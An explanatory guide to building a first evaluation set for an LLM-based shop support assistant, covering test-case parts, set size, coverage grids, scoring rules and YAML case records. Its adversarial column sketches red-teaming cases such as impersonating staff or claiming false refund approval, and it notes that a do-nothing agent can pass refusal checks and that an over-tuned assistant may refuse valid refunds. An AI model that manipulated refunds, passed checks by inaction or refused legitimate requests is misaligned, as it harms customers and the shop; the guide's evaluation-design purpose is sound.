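# Building a first evaluation set for a language model: choosing, writing and scoring a few dozen test cases

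## What a small first evaluation set is for

An evaluation set is a collection of test cases that a team runs to measure how well a language model, or a product built on one, behaves. Language models are now used in support desks, legal search tools and systems that write up clinical conversations. Ordinary software testing suits them poorly because a model can word its answer to the same question differently each time, several different answers may be acceptable, and a small edit to the model's instructions can change its behaviour in cases nobody thought to check. A first evaluation set usually holds between twenty and a hundred cases, which the team writes for its own product, often before that product has many users.

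### The parts of one test

In an invented example, an online shop has a support assistant that looks up orders and issues refunds, and the shop's team tests it on 40 cases. One case opens with a customer typing "Where is my order?" In the test database, this customer has a single order, due on 12 June.

A case consists of an input, the behaviour the team expects, and a rule for scoring the response. Here the input is the message and the database record. The team expects the assistant to look up the order and give the delivery date, and the scoring rule is that the reply must give 12 June. Each attempt at a case is a trial. Model outputs vary between runs, so the team may run the case five times and see four passes. A grader applies the scoring rule to each trial. A few lines of code can grade this case, but if the rule concerns tone or clarity, the grader may be a person or a second language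 model.

The transcript is the full record of a trial: the customer's message, the assistant's query to the order database, the result of that query, and the reply. The outcome is the state of the shop's systems when the trial ends, which may not match what the reply states. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent (an agent is a model that uses tools and acts over several steps). The agent may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The outcome hardly matters for "Where is my order?", since a lookup should change nothing, but it is most of what needs checking for a refund. A grader that looks only at the reply would pass an assistant that promises £30 and never sends it.

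Terms vary between guides. Anthropic's guide uses "task" for a case and "suite" for an evaluation set. Other guides use "trace" for a transcript and "golden set" for a collection of inputs with agreed answers.

### A team's own cases and public benchmarks

A public benchmark has the same parts, but everyone uses the same cases so that they can compare models in general. A team writes its own evaluation set to find out whether one system, with its own instructions, tools and data, does one job. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes the same distinction. The company's researchers use "frontier evals" to measure models across many domains, and its internal teams have built dozens of "contextual evals", each for a single product or workflow.

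The two kinds of test can give quite different pictures of the same models. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes an index of model capabilities based on benchmarks, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met about 65% of the grading criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that none of six reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though they included the two models at the top of Epoch's index.

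Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give some reasons for the gap in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Benchmark designers often calibrate their tests to show progress over earlier models, without reference to a human standard. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. A shop choosing a model can still use a leaderboard to draw up a shortlist, but the leaderboard will not show whether the assistant applies the shop's refund policy.

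### Why a few cases are enough at first

A new product has large, obvious faults, and fixing one tends to change the results of many cases at once. The argument for starting small is that a few dozen cases can reveal an effect that large on the pass rate (the share of cases that meet their scoring rule).

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes how the company's engineers started with about 20 queries that represented real use and could often see the effect of a change clearly. It gives the example of an early edit to the prompt (the written instructions that steer the model), which "might" raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. These percentages are illustrative, not measured. On 20 queries, that would be an increase from 6 passes to 16, which is large enough to notice without a statistical test.

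Swings of this size have been measured. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small open models on three kinds of task, with 30 cases of each kind and five versions of the prompt. When Commey appended a set of generic rules to the prompt, the model Qwen 2.5 fell from 26 passes out of 30 to 9 on answering questions from supplied documents with citations. The same rules raised its passes from 4 to 22 on extracting data in a strict machine-readable format. Thirty cases of each kind were plenty to reveal both effects, but a team that had written only extraction cases would have shipped the change as an improvement. A small set reveals large effects only on the behaviour it covers. The experiment is good evidence that such swings happen, but it is poor evidence of how often, because Commey generated many of the cases from templates, wrote both the prompts and the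 tests, and ran each case only once per prompt.

The argument weakens as the product gets better. Once the obvious faults are fixed, most edits change the pass rate by a few points, and each of the shop's 40 cases accounts for 2.5 points. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes this problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Engineers added an instruction limiting the length of the model's messages. They tested it for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and released it on 16 April. While investigating user complaints, they removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

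On 40 cases, a 3% drop is about one case, which ordinary variation between trials would hide. Size may not be the only reason the earlier evaluations missed the drop, because the post gives no case counts and those evaluations may have lacked the kind of task that the instruction harmed. To detect a difference of five points, Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per version, a figure that fits pass rates around 90%.

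At any stage, some failures are serious enough to fix after a single trial, without statistics. For example, the shop's assistant might refund an order to the wrong customer.

### How many cases to start with

Published advice on how many cases to start with ranges from 5 to several hundred. Part of that range reflects serious disagreement, but several of the numbers are counts of different things.

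OpenAI advises reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of the system and noting how it fails, a practice known as error analysis. Separately, it wants experts to write a set of agreed examples, and it gives the size of that set only as "dozens".

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, keep three counts apart:

- **Transcripts to read:** at least 100. A person annotates the first 30 or more without AI suggestions, because early suggestions can bias that person's judgement.
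- **Labelled examples for a model judge:** 100 to 200 for each failure mode (a specific, recurring way of going wrong) that a language model will grade. The labels show whether the judge agrees with an expert. A check in code with one rule may need only a few passing and a few failing examples.
- **Cases to run repeatedly:** no minimum. The set starts from important failures found while reading and often grows to 100 or more, with coverage of workflows and known failures deciding the final size.

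A team could therefore follow Husain and Shankar's advice exactly, reading 100 transcripts, and still begin with 30 test cases. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a figure of roughly 246 cases for estimating a pass rate of about 80% to within five points, which is a much stricter aim than finding out what is broken.

Sources that give a number of cases for a first set disagree on it. In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, Andrew Ng considers 5 enough to start. He worries that teams who think they need 100 or 1,000 examples will keep putting off writing them and go on judging outputs by hand. He recommends starting with a rough set, adding to it, and dropping cases that fail to distinguish one version of the system from another. He would let a team begin by checking only that a support agent calls the refund tool correctly, and leave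 the wording of its message for later.

Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends 20 to 50 cases based on real failures. It also warns against delay and adds the effect-size argument. It notes that product requirements translate naturally into cases early on, while a team that waits has to work out from a live system what success was supposed to mean.

Commey's report proposes a "Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite" with a practical lower bound of 100 test cases for early-stage systems, deliberately chosen to cover edge cases and hostile inputs. The suite is meant to let an outsider audit the evaluation, a more demanding purpose than helping the people who wrote it choose between two prompts. Commey describes the thresholds as starting points to adjust for risk and traffic.

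The widest gap seems to be between two pieces of Anthropic's own advice. *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, tells readers to "prioritize volume over quality", and one of its examples uses 1,000 labelled tweets. An older copy of the documentation mentions writing "hundreds of test cases". Prioritizing volume here means preferring many questions with slightly less reliable automatic grading to fewer questions that people grade carefully by hand. It doesn't justify careless test cases, and with 40 cases the trade-off barely arises because one person can read every answer.

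For a first set, the arguments for a smaller number of cases are stronger. Delay does definite harm, and Commey's own 30-case suites were large enough to catch a collapse. Five cases are enough to start with, but too few to cover a lookup, a refund, a refusal and the awkward variants of each. The argument for 100 cases becomes strong when people outside the team must rely on the result, or when a mistake would be expensive.

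### Why results often lead to no action

An evaluation set of any size is of little use if nobody knows what to do when a case fails, and this problem is common. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, including researchers, designers, software engineers and data scientists. The practitioners worked on products in health care, law, education and business software, at firms from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Most built on existing models rather than training their own.

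Twelve of the 19 said they started with "vibe checks", trying the product and going by their impression. Seventeen collected feedback from users, fifteen worked with domain experts, and thirteen ran automated tests, though only three used a language model as a grader. Several consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran a full benchmark suite to evaluate a finished product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Another interview study, *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), describes test sets that were often only a list of examples in a shared document.

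Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, the problem the paper is named after. Van der Maden and colleagues trace it to two causes. Many results are too vague to act on. One tester found a chatbot patronising, and the team accepted the criticism but could not tell whether to change its tone, its persona or the length of its replies. Other results are specific but have no obvious source, because a poor score may come from the prompt, the model, the search component that supplies documents, or some combination. One practitioner reported getting a score of 4.6 out of ten and having no idea what had caused it.

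One practitioner in the interviews had asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly on "groundedness", meaning whether its answers rest on the customer's documents. No one answered, and more test cases would not have helped, because the difficulty had little to do with measurement.

The participants came through professional networks, social media and conferences, so they probably lean towards people who already care about evaluation, and the study relies on their own reports of what they do. The models they used in early 2025 are well behind today's, but neither cause depends much on how capable the model is, and a product with several interacting parts is still as hard to diagnose.

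Individual cases with transcripts partly solve the second problem. If "Where is my order?" fails, the transcript shows whether the assistant never queried the database, fetched the wrong order, or misread the date. Each needs a different fix. Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to write down each component's likeliest failure, how they would detect it, and what they could adjust in response. They also recommend making one change at a time and recording its effect before making the next. For the shop, planning a response means deciding before the first run who will act if a refund case fails, and whether the assistant may keep issuing refunds in the meantime.

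## Deciding what to test and how to divide the cases

Before writing any cases, a team should settle which decision the results will inform. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, also starts with defining the objective, then moves on to collecting data and choosing metrics. The shop might be deciding whether to release its assistant, which of two prompts to use, or which model to build on, and each decision needs somewhat different cases.

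### How the decision changes the cases

To decide on a release, the team needs to know how well the assistant does in absolute terms. The set needs ordinary requests, because customers will mostly send those, and cases for any failure bad enough to stop the release. The team also has to say in advance how many failures of each kind it would accept. For refunds to the wrong customer, it may accept none.

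When a team is choosing between two prompts, a case helps only if the prompts get different results on it. If, for example, both prompts pass 28 of the 40 cases and both fail another 4, only the remaining 8 help the team choose. The set should therefore lean towards cases that the current prompt sometimes fails. It also needs cases on behaviour that the team does not intend to change, because a new prompt can make that behaviour worse. In Commey's experiment, the generic rules improved data extraction but badly damaged cited answers.

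When the team is choosing between models, the danger is that the cases are too easy, since recent models will probably all manage a simple order lookup. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review startup that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at each coding problem and didn't measure its gains on longer, more complex tasks, so the company built a new set of multi-step tests. The shop might similarly test a conversation in which a customer has two orders, one broken item and a question about delivery. The team would also record response time and cost per case, which it may use to choose between two models that pass equally often.

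The shop's first decision is whether to release the assistant, and its team picks the 40 cases with that in mind.

### From "helpful and accurate" to statements two people can check

The shop's assistant may issue refunds of up to $100 without asking staff. The shop's managers want it to be "helpful and accurate", which is too vague to test.

Commey breaks the same two words into specific requirements for a chatbot that answers from a company's documents. To be "helpful", it must respond within five seconds, give next steps the user can act on, and avoid jargon. To be "accurate", it must make factual claims that the documents support, give dates and numbers that match them, and refuse to answer when the documents are insufficient.

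Anthropic suggests that such statements should be clear enough for two experts working separately to agree on whether a response passes. The five-second limit and the matching dates easily meet that standard, but "no jargon" doesn't, because two people could disagree about whether "store credit" is jargon. The team would first have to list the banned words or collect some examples.

The shop's team might write these four statements:

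- The delivery date in the reply matches the date in the order record.
- Everything the reply says about returns agrees with the shop's written policy.
- If the policy allows a refund, the shop's records show one for the right order and the right amount when the conversation ends.
- If the assistant cannot do what the customer wants, it says so and passes the conversation to a member of staff.

Two people with the order record and the policy should agree on all four in nearly every case. Where they disagree, the policy may have a gap. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the system should handle unusual cases. For instance, if a customer returns a $95 lamp and also wants the $8 postage back, the total is $103, and it may be unclear whether the $100 limit applies to the item or to the whole payment. The team can't write the expected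 behaviour until someone with authority over refunds decides, and it is better to ask before the release.

Starting from what people want also keeps the team from measuring things just because they are easy to count. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, starts with the priorities of the people a system affects and turns those into things to measure, rather than relying on convenient proxies. For the shop, one such proxy would be the share of conversations that end without staff getting involved, which rises just as much when a customer gives up in frustration as when a customer gets a refund.

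### Why generic metrics mislead

A team can also avoid this work by relying solely on ready-made academic metrics such as BLEU, a practice OpenAI lists among its "anti-patterns". BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many words and short phrases a response shares with a reference answer.

A metric based on shared wording can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference answer is "Your order will arrive on 12 June". The reply "Your order will arrive on 21 June" gives the wrong date but shares six of its seven words with the reference, so it would score higher than "It should reach you by 12 June", which is correct but shares only two of its seven.

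Newer metrics compare meaning, but they still match human judgement only loosely. Drawing on earlier studies, Commey puts the correlation between human judgement and one of these metrics, BERTScore, at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Commey also says a common sign of trouble is that automatic scores rise while users become less satisfied, sometimes because a team has learned to add keywords that raise the score.

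Generic metrics have some use where a good answer should resemble a reference. OpenAI's example for summarising transcripts sets a target for ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, alongside a separate score for coherence. For the shop, almost everything that matters is a particular fact or action, so checking the date or the refund record directly is easier and more reliable.

### The coverage grid

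Once the team has written down the behaviours, it needs to spread its 40 cases over them without leaving large gaps. It uses a coverage grid, a table with users' intents (what they want) as rows and levels of difficulty as columns. OpenAI recommends including typical, edge and adversarial cases, and the shop uses these as its columns. An edge case is a legitimate request that is unusual or awkward to handle. In an adversarial case, someone tries to make the assistant misbehave.

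The grid below is invented. Each cell gives a number of cases and one example.

| Intent | Typical | Edge | Adversarial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 5: "Where is my order?" | 3: the customer has two open orders | 1: asks for another customer's delivery address | 9 |
| Refund | 6: a $40 mug arrived broken | 7: a $95 lamp plus $8 postage | 5: claims a manager has approved $300 | 18 |
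| Policy or product question | 3: "How long do I have to return shoes?" | 3: a message that only says "returns" | 1: asks for internal pricing rules | 7 |
| Anything that needs a person | 2: a complaint about a courier | 3: a complaint and a refund request in one message | 1: pretends to be staff taking over the chat | 6 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** | **8** | **40** |

The cases come from four sources. The team takes 16 from logs of real customer messages, which could come from the shop's existing support desk if the assistant has no users yet. Experts, here the senior support staff who know the refund policy, supply 8. Another 8 come from red-teaming, in which people try to make the assistant fail. The team writes the last 8 by imagining what could go wrong at each step.

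To keep the example simple, the cases in the typical column come from logs, those in the edge column from experts and imagined failures, and those in the adversarial column from red-teaming. Real logs also contain plenty of odd requests, and a team that finds a good edge case there should use it.

Commey describes a common split of 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard cases, which would give the shop 20, 12 and 8 of its 40 cases. The shop moves four cases from easy to medium, making the split 16, 16 and 8, because its refund policy has many special cases. There is no strong evidence for either split. The grid is useful mainly because an empty cell is easy to see, while in a plain list of 40 cases, 15 versions of "Where is my order?" can go unnoticed.

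### Testing both sides of a behaviour

For each behaviour, the set should include cases where the assistant ought to do it and cases where it ought not to. If all 18 refund cases came from customers who deserved a refund, an assistant that refunded everyone who asked would pass all of them, and every edit that made it more generous would look like an improvement.

Anthropic met this problem when it built evaluations for web search in Claude.ai, its chat product. The team wanted the model to search when a question needed fresh information and to answer from its own knowledge otherwise. Testing only whether it searched when it should could have led to a model that searched for almost everything. So the team included both questions that should trigger a search, such as one about the weather, and questions that should not, such as "who founded Apple?" Getting the balance right took many rounds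 of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation, and the team still adds cases as new examples turn up.

The shop splits its refund cases evenly, with 9 where the assistant should pay and 9 where it should not. An assistant that pays everyone and one that pays nobody would now each pass 9 of the 18, so the team should report the two halves separately.

The most informative cases often come in near-identical pairs. Commey gives two questions for a shop, one about returning a damaged item and one about returning an item the customer has changed their mind about. The questions are worded similarly, but a different policy applies to each. The shop could write a similar pair about its broken $40 mug, with the customer reporting it within the return period in one case and a year later in the other. If the assistant treats both alike, it has probably learned to react to the word "broken".

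The test set also needs conversations that the assistant should hand to staff and ones it should handle itself. Commey notes that an assistant that escalates too readily swamps staff with trivial requests, while one that escalates too rarely leaves frustrated customers unable to reach a person. For example, a request for a $140 refund should go to a person, but one for $60 should not. Refusals also need testing in both directions, and pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording are a good way to do this.

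Even the adversarial column should include requests that the assistant ought to grant. In four of the shop's five adversarial refund cases, the customer tries to get money they are not owed. In the fifth, a customer with a valid claim writes "ignore my last message, I've found the receipt". This looks a little like an attempt to override the assistant's instructions, and an assistant tuned only against attacks might refuse to pay.

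### Dividing the cases by traffic or by cost

There are two main ways to divide the cases among groups. One is to match each group's share of real traffic. The other is to give more cases to groups where a failure would do more harm.

In Commey's example, a support desk receives 40% order inquiries, 25% return requests, 20% product questions, 10% complaints and 5% off-topic messages. If the shop's traffic had the same mix, a proportional set of 40 cases would have 16 on order status, 10 on refunds, 8 on policy and products, and 6 on everything else. The grid above has 9, 18, 7 and 6 because the shop moved cases from order status to refunds, where mistakes cost more.

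A rough calculation with invented figures supports the move. Suppose 1,000 messages include 400 order inquiries and 250 refund requests, and the assistant gets 2% of each wrong. That makes 8 wrong answers about orders and 5 wrong refunds. If a wrong answer about an order costs $4 in staff time and a wrong refund costs $60, the order mistakes cost $32 and the refund mistakes $300. Traffic still matters, since a cheap mistake that happens thousands of times can outweigh an expensive one that almost never happens. The failure rate is the weak point, because the team has to guess it before running the set.

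Published advice recommends both matching real usage and favouring certain cases. OpenAI considers it a mistake to build a set that does not reproduce real traffic patterns. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they don't match real usage, but also advises teams to prioritise cases by their impact on users. Commey recommends proportional representation in one place and over-sampling known difficult cases in another. A team with 40 cases cannot follow all of this advice exactly. If one message in 500 is an attack, a proportional set of 40 would contain an average of 0.08 attacks, which in practice means none.

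The total score also means something different under each method. AI 800-3, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. A team can roughly estimate generalized accuracy from a few dozen cases drawn at random from traffic. If the cases are weighted by how much a failure would matter, the score measures only benchmark accuracy unless the team reweights it to match traffic.

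Suppose the shop's assistant handles half of all refund requests correctly and everything else perfectly. The same assistant would pass 35 of 40 cases (about 88%) on the proportional set and 31 of 40 (about 78%) on the set weighted by cost. Neither total shows that it gets half of its refund requests wrong.

That is the main reason to report scores by group. In Commey's experiment, the generic rules moved Qwen 2.5's scores on extraction and on cited answers sharply in opposite directions, but its total across all three kinds of task only went from 50 of 90 to 48. Anyone looking only at the total would probably have ignored the change. Scores for small groups should appear as counts, such as "5 of 6", because percentages make them look more precise than they are.

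For a first set that informs a release, it is better to divide the cases by how serious a mistake would be, provided that every common request keeps at least a few cases. The team is mostly looking for serious faults, and it will find few of them by testing the same easy lookup 16 times. Dividing by traffic is better when someone needs a forecast, such as how many conversations a week the assistant will handle without help. Either way, the shop should not tell its managers that "the assistant is right 78% of the time".

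### What NIST's draft framework asks for at this stage

NIST, a US government agency, published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) in August 2026. It sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A "TEVV-Athlon" is a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the shop, a run of the 40 cases would probably count as an Event, and the correctness of refunds would belong to a Block. NIST took public comments on the draft until 6 October.

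Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". Choosing what to test falls within the first two. The organisation first states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them, then decides what to measure and how. The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass.

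An earlier NIST document, the *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on AI testing, distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the needs of a particular use. The objectives have to come first partly because nobody can validate a system without knowing what its owner wants it for. The shop's assistant could fully meet its written specification and still be useless to the shop if the specification left out half of what customers ask.

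The draft's order of work is worth copying, even though a team of three people with 40 cases has little need for its vocabulary and its general method has to cover everything from simple statistical models to agents. Marks, a consultant who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, has seen organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Before relying on any results, he would want to know what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test.

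The team can answer the last of these, at least partly, before it runs any cases. The shop's grid has 12 cells. Covering two languages and three lengths of conversation as well would bring it to 72, more than the number of cases the team has. NIST notes that, in general, the number of combinations worth testing grows much faster than the time and budget available. So the shop leaves out messages in Spanish, photographs of damaged goods and conversations that run over several days, and it lists these omissions next to the grid. If the shop later opens the assistant to Spanish-speaking customers, nobody should take the old results as evidence that the assistant is ready for them.

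## What each test case should record

Each of the 40 slots in the shop team's grid has a label such as "refund, edge", which doesn't specify what the customer types, what the order database contains or which responses pass. The team should keep these details in one record per case, because otherwise only the case's author will know how to run it.

### A complete record

In this invented case, a customer wants $140 back for a coffee machine that arrived cracked. The claim is valid but over the assistant's $100 limit, so the assistant should hand the case to staff without issuing a refund. The record is in YAML, a plain-text format that shows structure by indentation, and the team chose the field names.

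```yaml
id: refund-over-limit-01
input:
  system_prompt: prompts/support-v3.md
  documents: [policies/refunds-2026-11.md]
  history: []
  message: "The coffee machine in order 5512 arrived cracked. I want my $140 back."
starting_state:
  database: fixtures/shop-base.sql
  customer: C-207
  order: {id: 5512, item: coffee machine, paid: 140, delivered: 2026-11-05}
  clock: 2026-11-10
simulated_customer:
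  facts: "The water tank has a crack down one side."
  if_offered_part: "No, I want the full $140."
  max_turns: 8
expected:
  must:
    - "Hand order 5512 to staff as a refund request."
    - "Tell the customer that staff will decide."
  must_not:
    - "Issue a refund of any amount."
    - "Promise the customer the $140."
scoring:
  pass_when: all_checks_pass
  database_checks:
    - {table: handoffs, new_rows: 1, order_id: 5512}
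    - {table: refunds, new_rows: 0}
    - {table: orders, changed_rows: 0}
  judge_checks:
    - "Does the assistant tell the customer that staff will decide?"
    - "Does the assistant avoid promising the $140?"
reference_solution:
  - look_up_order: 5512
  - hand_to_staff: {order_id: 5512, note: "Cracked on arrival, $140"}
  - reply: "I can't approve a refund this large, so I've asked a colleague to decide."
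source: "expert: support team lead"
date: 2026-11-12
tags: [refund, edge, should-not-pay]
reason: "The claim is valid but over the limit, so paying looks helpful."
author: dana
```

The `id` is a permanent name that lets the team follow a case from one run to the next. Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), numbers cases from 1 if they have no identifiers, according to AISI's *Datasets* guide. If someone adds a case at the top of the file, every number shifts by one, and last week's failure on case 12 seems to belong to a different test.

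### The input and the starting state

The `input` block holds everything the assistant can read when the trial begins. `system_prompt` points to the file with its standing instructions, and `documents` points to the refund policy. `history` is empty because the conversation starts here. A case taken from the middle of a conversation needs the earlier messages, because the assistant can't interpret "Yes, do that" without them. `message` gives the customer's exact words. If the record just said "customer asks for a large refund", each tester would word the request differently, and a change in the result might come from the wording.

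If the team is comparing two system prompts, the test case records only a default prompt, and the log of each run must include the version the assistant used.

`starting_state` describes the shop's systems before the first message. `database` names a saved copy of the test data, `customer` is the account making the request, and `order` adds the purchase. Without these lines, the lookup may find no order, or one with a different price, and the assistant will then fail for reasons unrelated to refunds.

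`clock` sets the date the assistant sees. The machine arrived on 5 November and the customer complains five days later, so without a fixed date, anyone running the case a year later would be testing a late return. Public benchmarks have had this problem. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline and retail customers. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of its 50 airline tasks. Some of the excluded tasks referred to dates that had passed, which made the requested action impossible.

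### Four ways to state the expected behaviour

| Form | Suits | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| One exact answer | Labels, amounts and other facts with a fixed form | The refund for the broken mug is $40 |
| A set of acceptable answers | Tasks with a few right results that someone can list | A refund or a replacement, where the policy allows either |
| Properties that any good answer has | Explanations, summaries and other free text | The reply tells the customer that staff will decide |
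| Things that must not happen | Limits on money, privacy and safety | The assistant issues no refund |

If the record omits the expected behaviour, whoever reads the response has to invent a standard on the spot, and the response will probably influence that standard.

Recording an exact answer works well when the product needs to return one. In an example from OpenAI, a model sorts shop customers' messages into five categories and must return only the label, such as `order_status`. An exact answer works badly when it is more precise than the task requires. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. Anthropic found several faults in the benchmark, including a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after these faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive setup.

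A set of acceptable answers can leave out a valid one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise listing every end state that a successful agent could reach, but this is hard to do in advance. Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking case in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. If the shop's assistant found a similar loophole, the team would have to add the new answer or close the loophole. *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese benchmark modelled on τ-bench, reports that some τ-bench tasks still have no single determinate right outcome, even after revisions.

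When a prompt has too many acceptable replies to list, the test case can record the properties a good reply should have. These should be specific, like the team's four statements about behaviour. In OpenAI's example, a reply about an order's status should include the status, the estimated arrival date and the tracking number.

One weakness of prohibitions is that an assistant that does nothing satisfies them all. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passed these if the database was unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses therefore passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o. Sierra, the company that publishes the benchmark, has since released a broad set of fixes to the tasks.

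The shop's case would have the same problem if its only check were "no refund issued", because an assistant that crashed on the first message would pass. So the record also requires a new row in the `handoffs` table and a reply that tells the customer what will happen.

### The scoring rule must follow from the input

The `scoring` block turns the expected behaviour into checks. The `pass_when` rule says that a trial passes only if every check passes. Code runs the three database checks, and a model judge answers the two questions about the reply. Without a written rule, one reviewer might pass an assistant that politely refused the refund but never contacted staff, while another might fail it.

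The second database check requires no new refunds. If it only required each refund to be $100 or less, an assistant could pay $100 and then $40 and still pass. The third check covers things that should not have changed. Without it, an assistant that handed the request to staff but also cancelled the order would pass.

Everything the grader checks must follow from the input, which here includes the standing instructions, the documents and whatever the tools return. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of technical command-line tasks for agents. A task requires a script but doesn't specify a file path, while the tests assume a particular one, so an agent that saves a perfect script elsewhere fails. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found a similar fault in its own tasks. In some, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but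 the grader passed only agents that exceeded it, so models that ignored the instruction did better than models that followed it.

Faults in published tasks are common enough to change scores noticeably. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in a May revision, and the largest improvement among the agents shown was 12.1%.

Bercovich (2026), who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, sets the standard in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that meeting the instructions "implies passing the tests". Bercovich advises against explaining the tests to the agent or telling it which steps to take, arguing that each extra word is another chance to introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests miss.

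If the shop's handoff check also required the reason code `OVER_LIMIT`, but neither the prompt nor the tool's description mentioned that code, an assistant that did everything right would fail. The team should then drop the requirement or document the code. If the prompt and the policy both omit the $100 limit, the model can't be blamed for exceeding it, but the case has revealed a real fault in the product. The team should then add the limit to the prompt and keep the check. This is one way a product test differs from a public benchmark, which doesn't test the task's instructions.

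The `reference_solution` gives a set of actions and a reply that pass every check. The team can run it through the graders to confirm that the case is solvable and the checks work. Without one, the team may spend days trying to improve the assistant on a case that nothing could pass.

A reference solution can also show that its author used knowledge the assistant lacks. Bercovich is suspicious of solutions that go straight to the answer without investigating. In the shop's record, the customer gives the order number and the solution looks it up. If the customer had written only "my coffee machine arrived cracked", a solution that began with order 5512 would depend on the author's memory. It would need to search the customer's orders first.

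### Source, date, tags, reason and author

The last five fields don't affect a trial, so they are easy to skip, but the team will need them when it interprets or edits the set.

The `source` field shows that this case came from the support team lead. Unless the team records sources, it can't later tell whether a failure involves a real customer's message or an imagined situation.

`date` matters because policies change. If the shop raises the limit to $150 in January, the right response to this customer becomes a refund, but an assistant that gives one will fail the old test case. Dates let the team find every refund case written before the change. Some of the airline tasks that Princeton HAL excluded had expected answers that contradicted the benchmark's own policy, for example by cancelling flights that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel.

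The `tags` place the case in the coverage grid and mark it as one where the assistant should not pay. Without them, somebody has to sort the 40 cases by hand before reporting results for any group. Inspect can also use such labels to run part of a set, which is useful after a change that affects only refunds.

The `reason` field explains what this case adds. The customer here has a valid claim, while the customer who claims that a manager approved $300 is trying to trick the assistant, and an assistant could handle one correctly and the other badly. Without that explanation, someone tidying the file six months later might mistake the two cases for duplicates and delete this one. The `author` field names the person to ask when a failure looks unfair. That person may have left by then, so it is worth writing the reason in full.

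### What conversations and agents add

If a test scores only one reply, its record can end with the customer's message. In the refund case, the assistant may first ask what is broken or offer $100 as a compromise, so the record also needs to describe how the customer would respond.

The simplest way to supply the customer's messages is a script, a fixed list sent in order. A script is cheap and repeatable, and it works when the customer would say the same things whatever the assistant replied. It fails when the assistant asks an unexpected question and the next scripted message doesn't answer it. Alternatively, a second language model can play the customer, following notes in the record. In the shop's case, `facts` gives the details it may reveal, `if_offered_part` stops it from accepting a partial refund, and `max_turns` ends the conversation after eight customer messages. Without these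 notes, the simulated customer might settle for $100 in one trial and invent a burn injury in the next.

EvalScope's *tau2 bench* page shows a real record of this kind from τ²-bench. A customer called Emma Kim wants to cancel a flight. The notes give her user ID and instruct the simulator, if the agent refuses, to mention that she was told she didn't need insurance. They add that she doesn't want to cancel without a refund. A separate `purpose` field, much like the shop's `reason`, records that the agent should refuse even after hearing this.

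The assistant must not see the simulator's notes. Harbor, a framework for running agents in isolated environments, gives the instruction only to the simulated user. According to Harbor's *Simulate a user*, the agent under test has to learn the task through the conversation, and the grader runs afterwards.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used τ-bench for its tests, concluded that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for people. A small team can test this by having a colleague play the customer in a few cases while keeping the assistant and the checks the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes the same comparison between people and simulated users.

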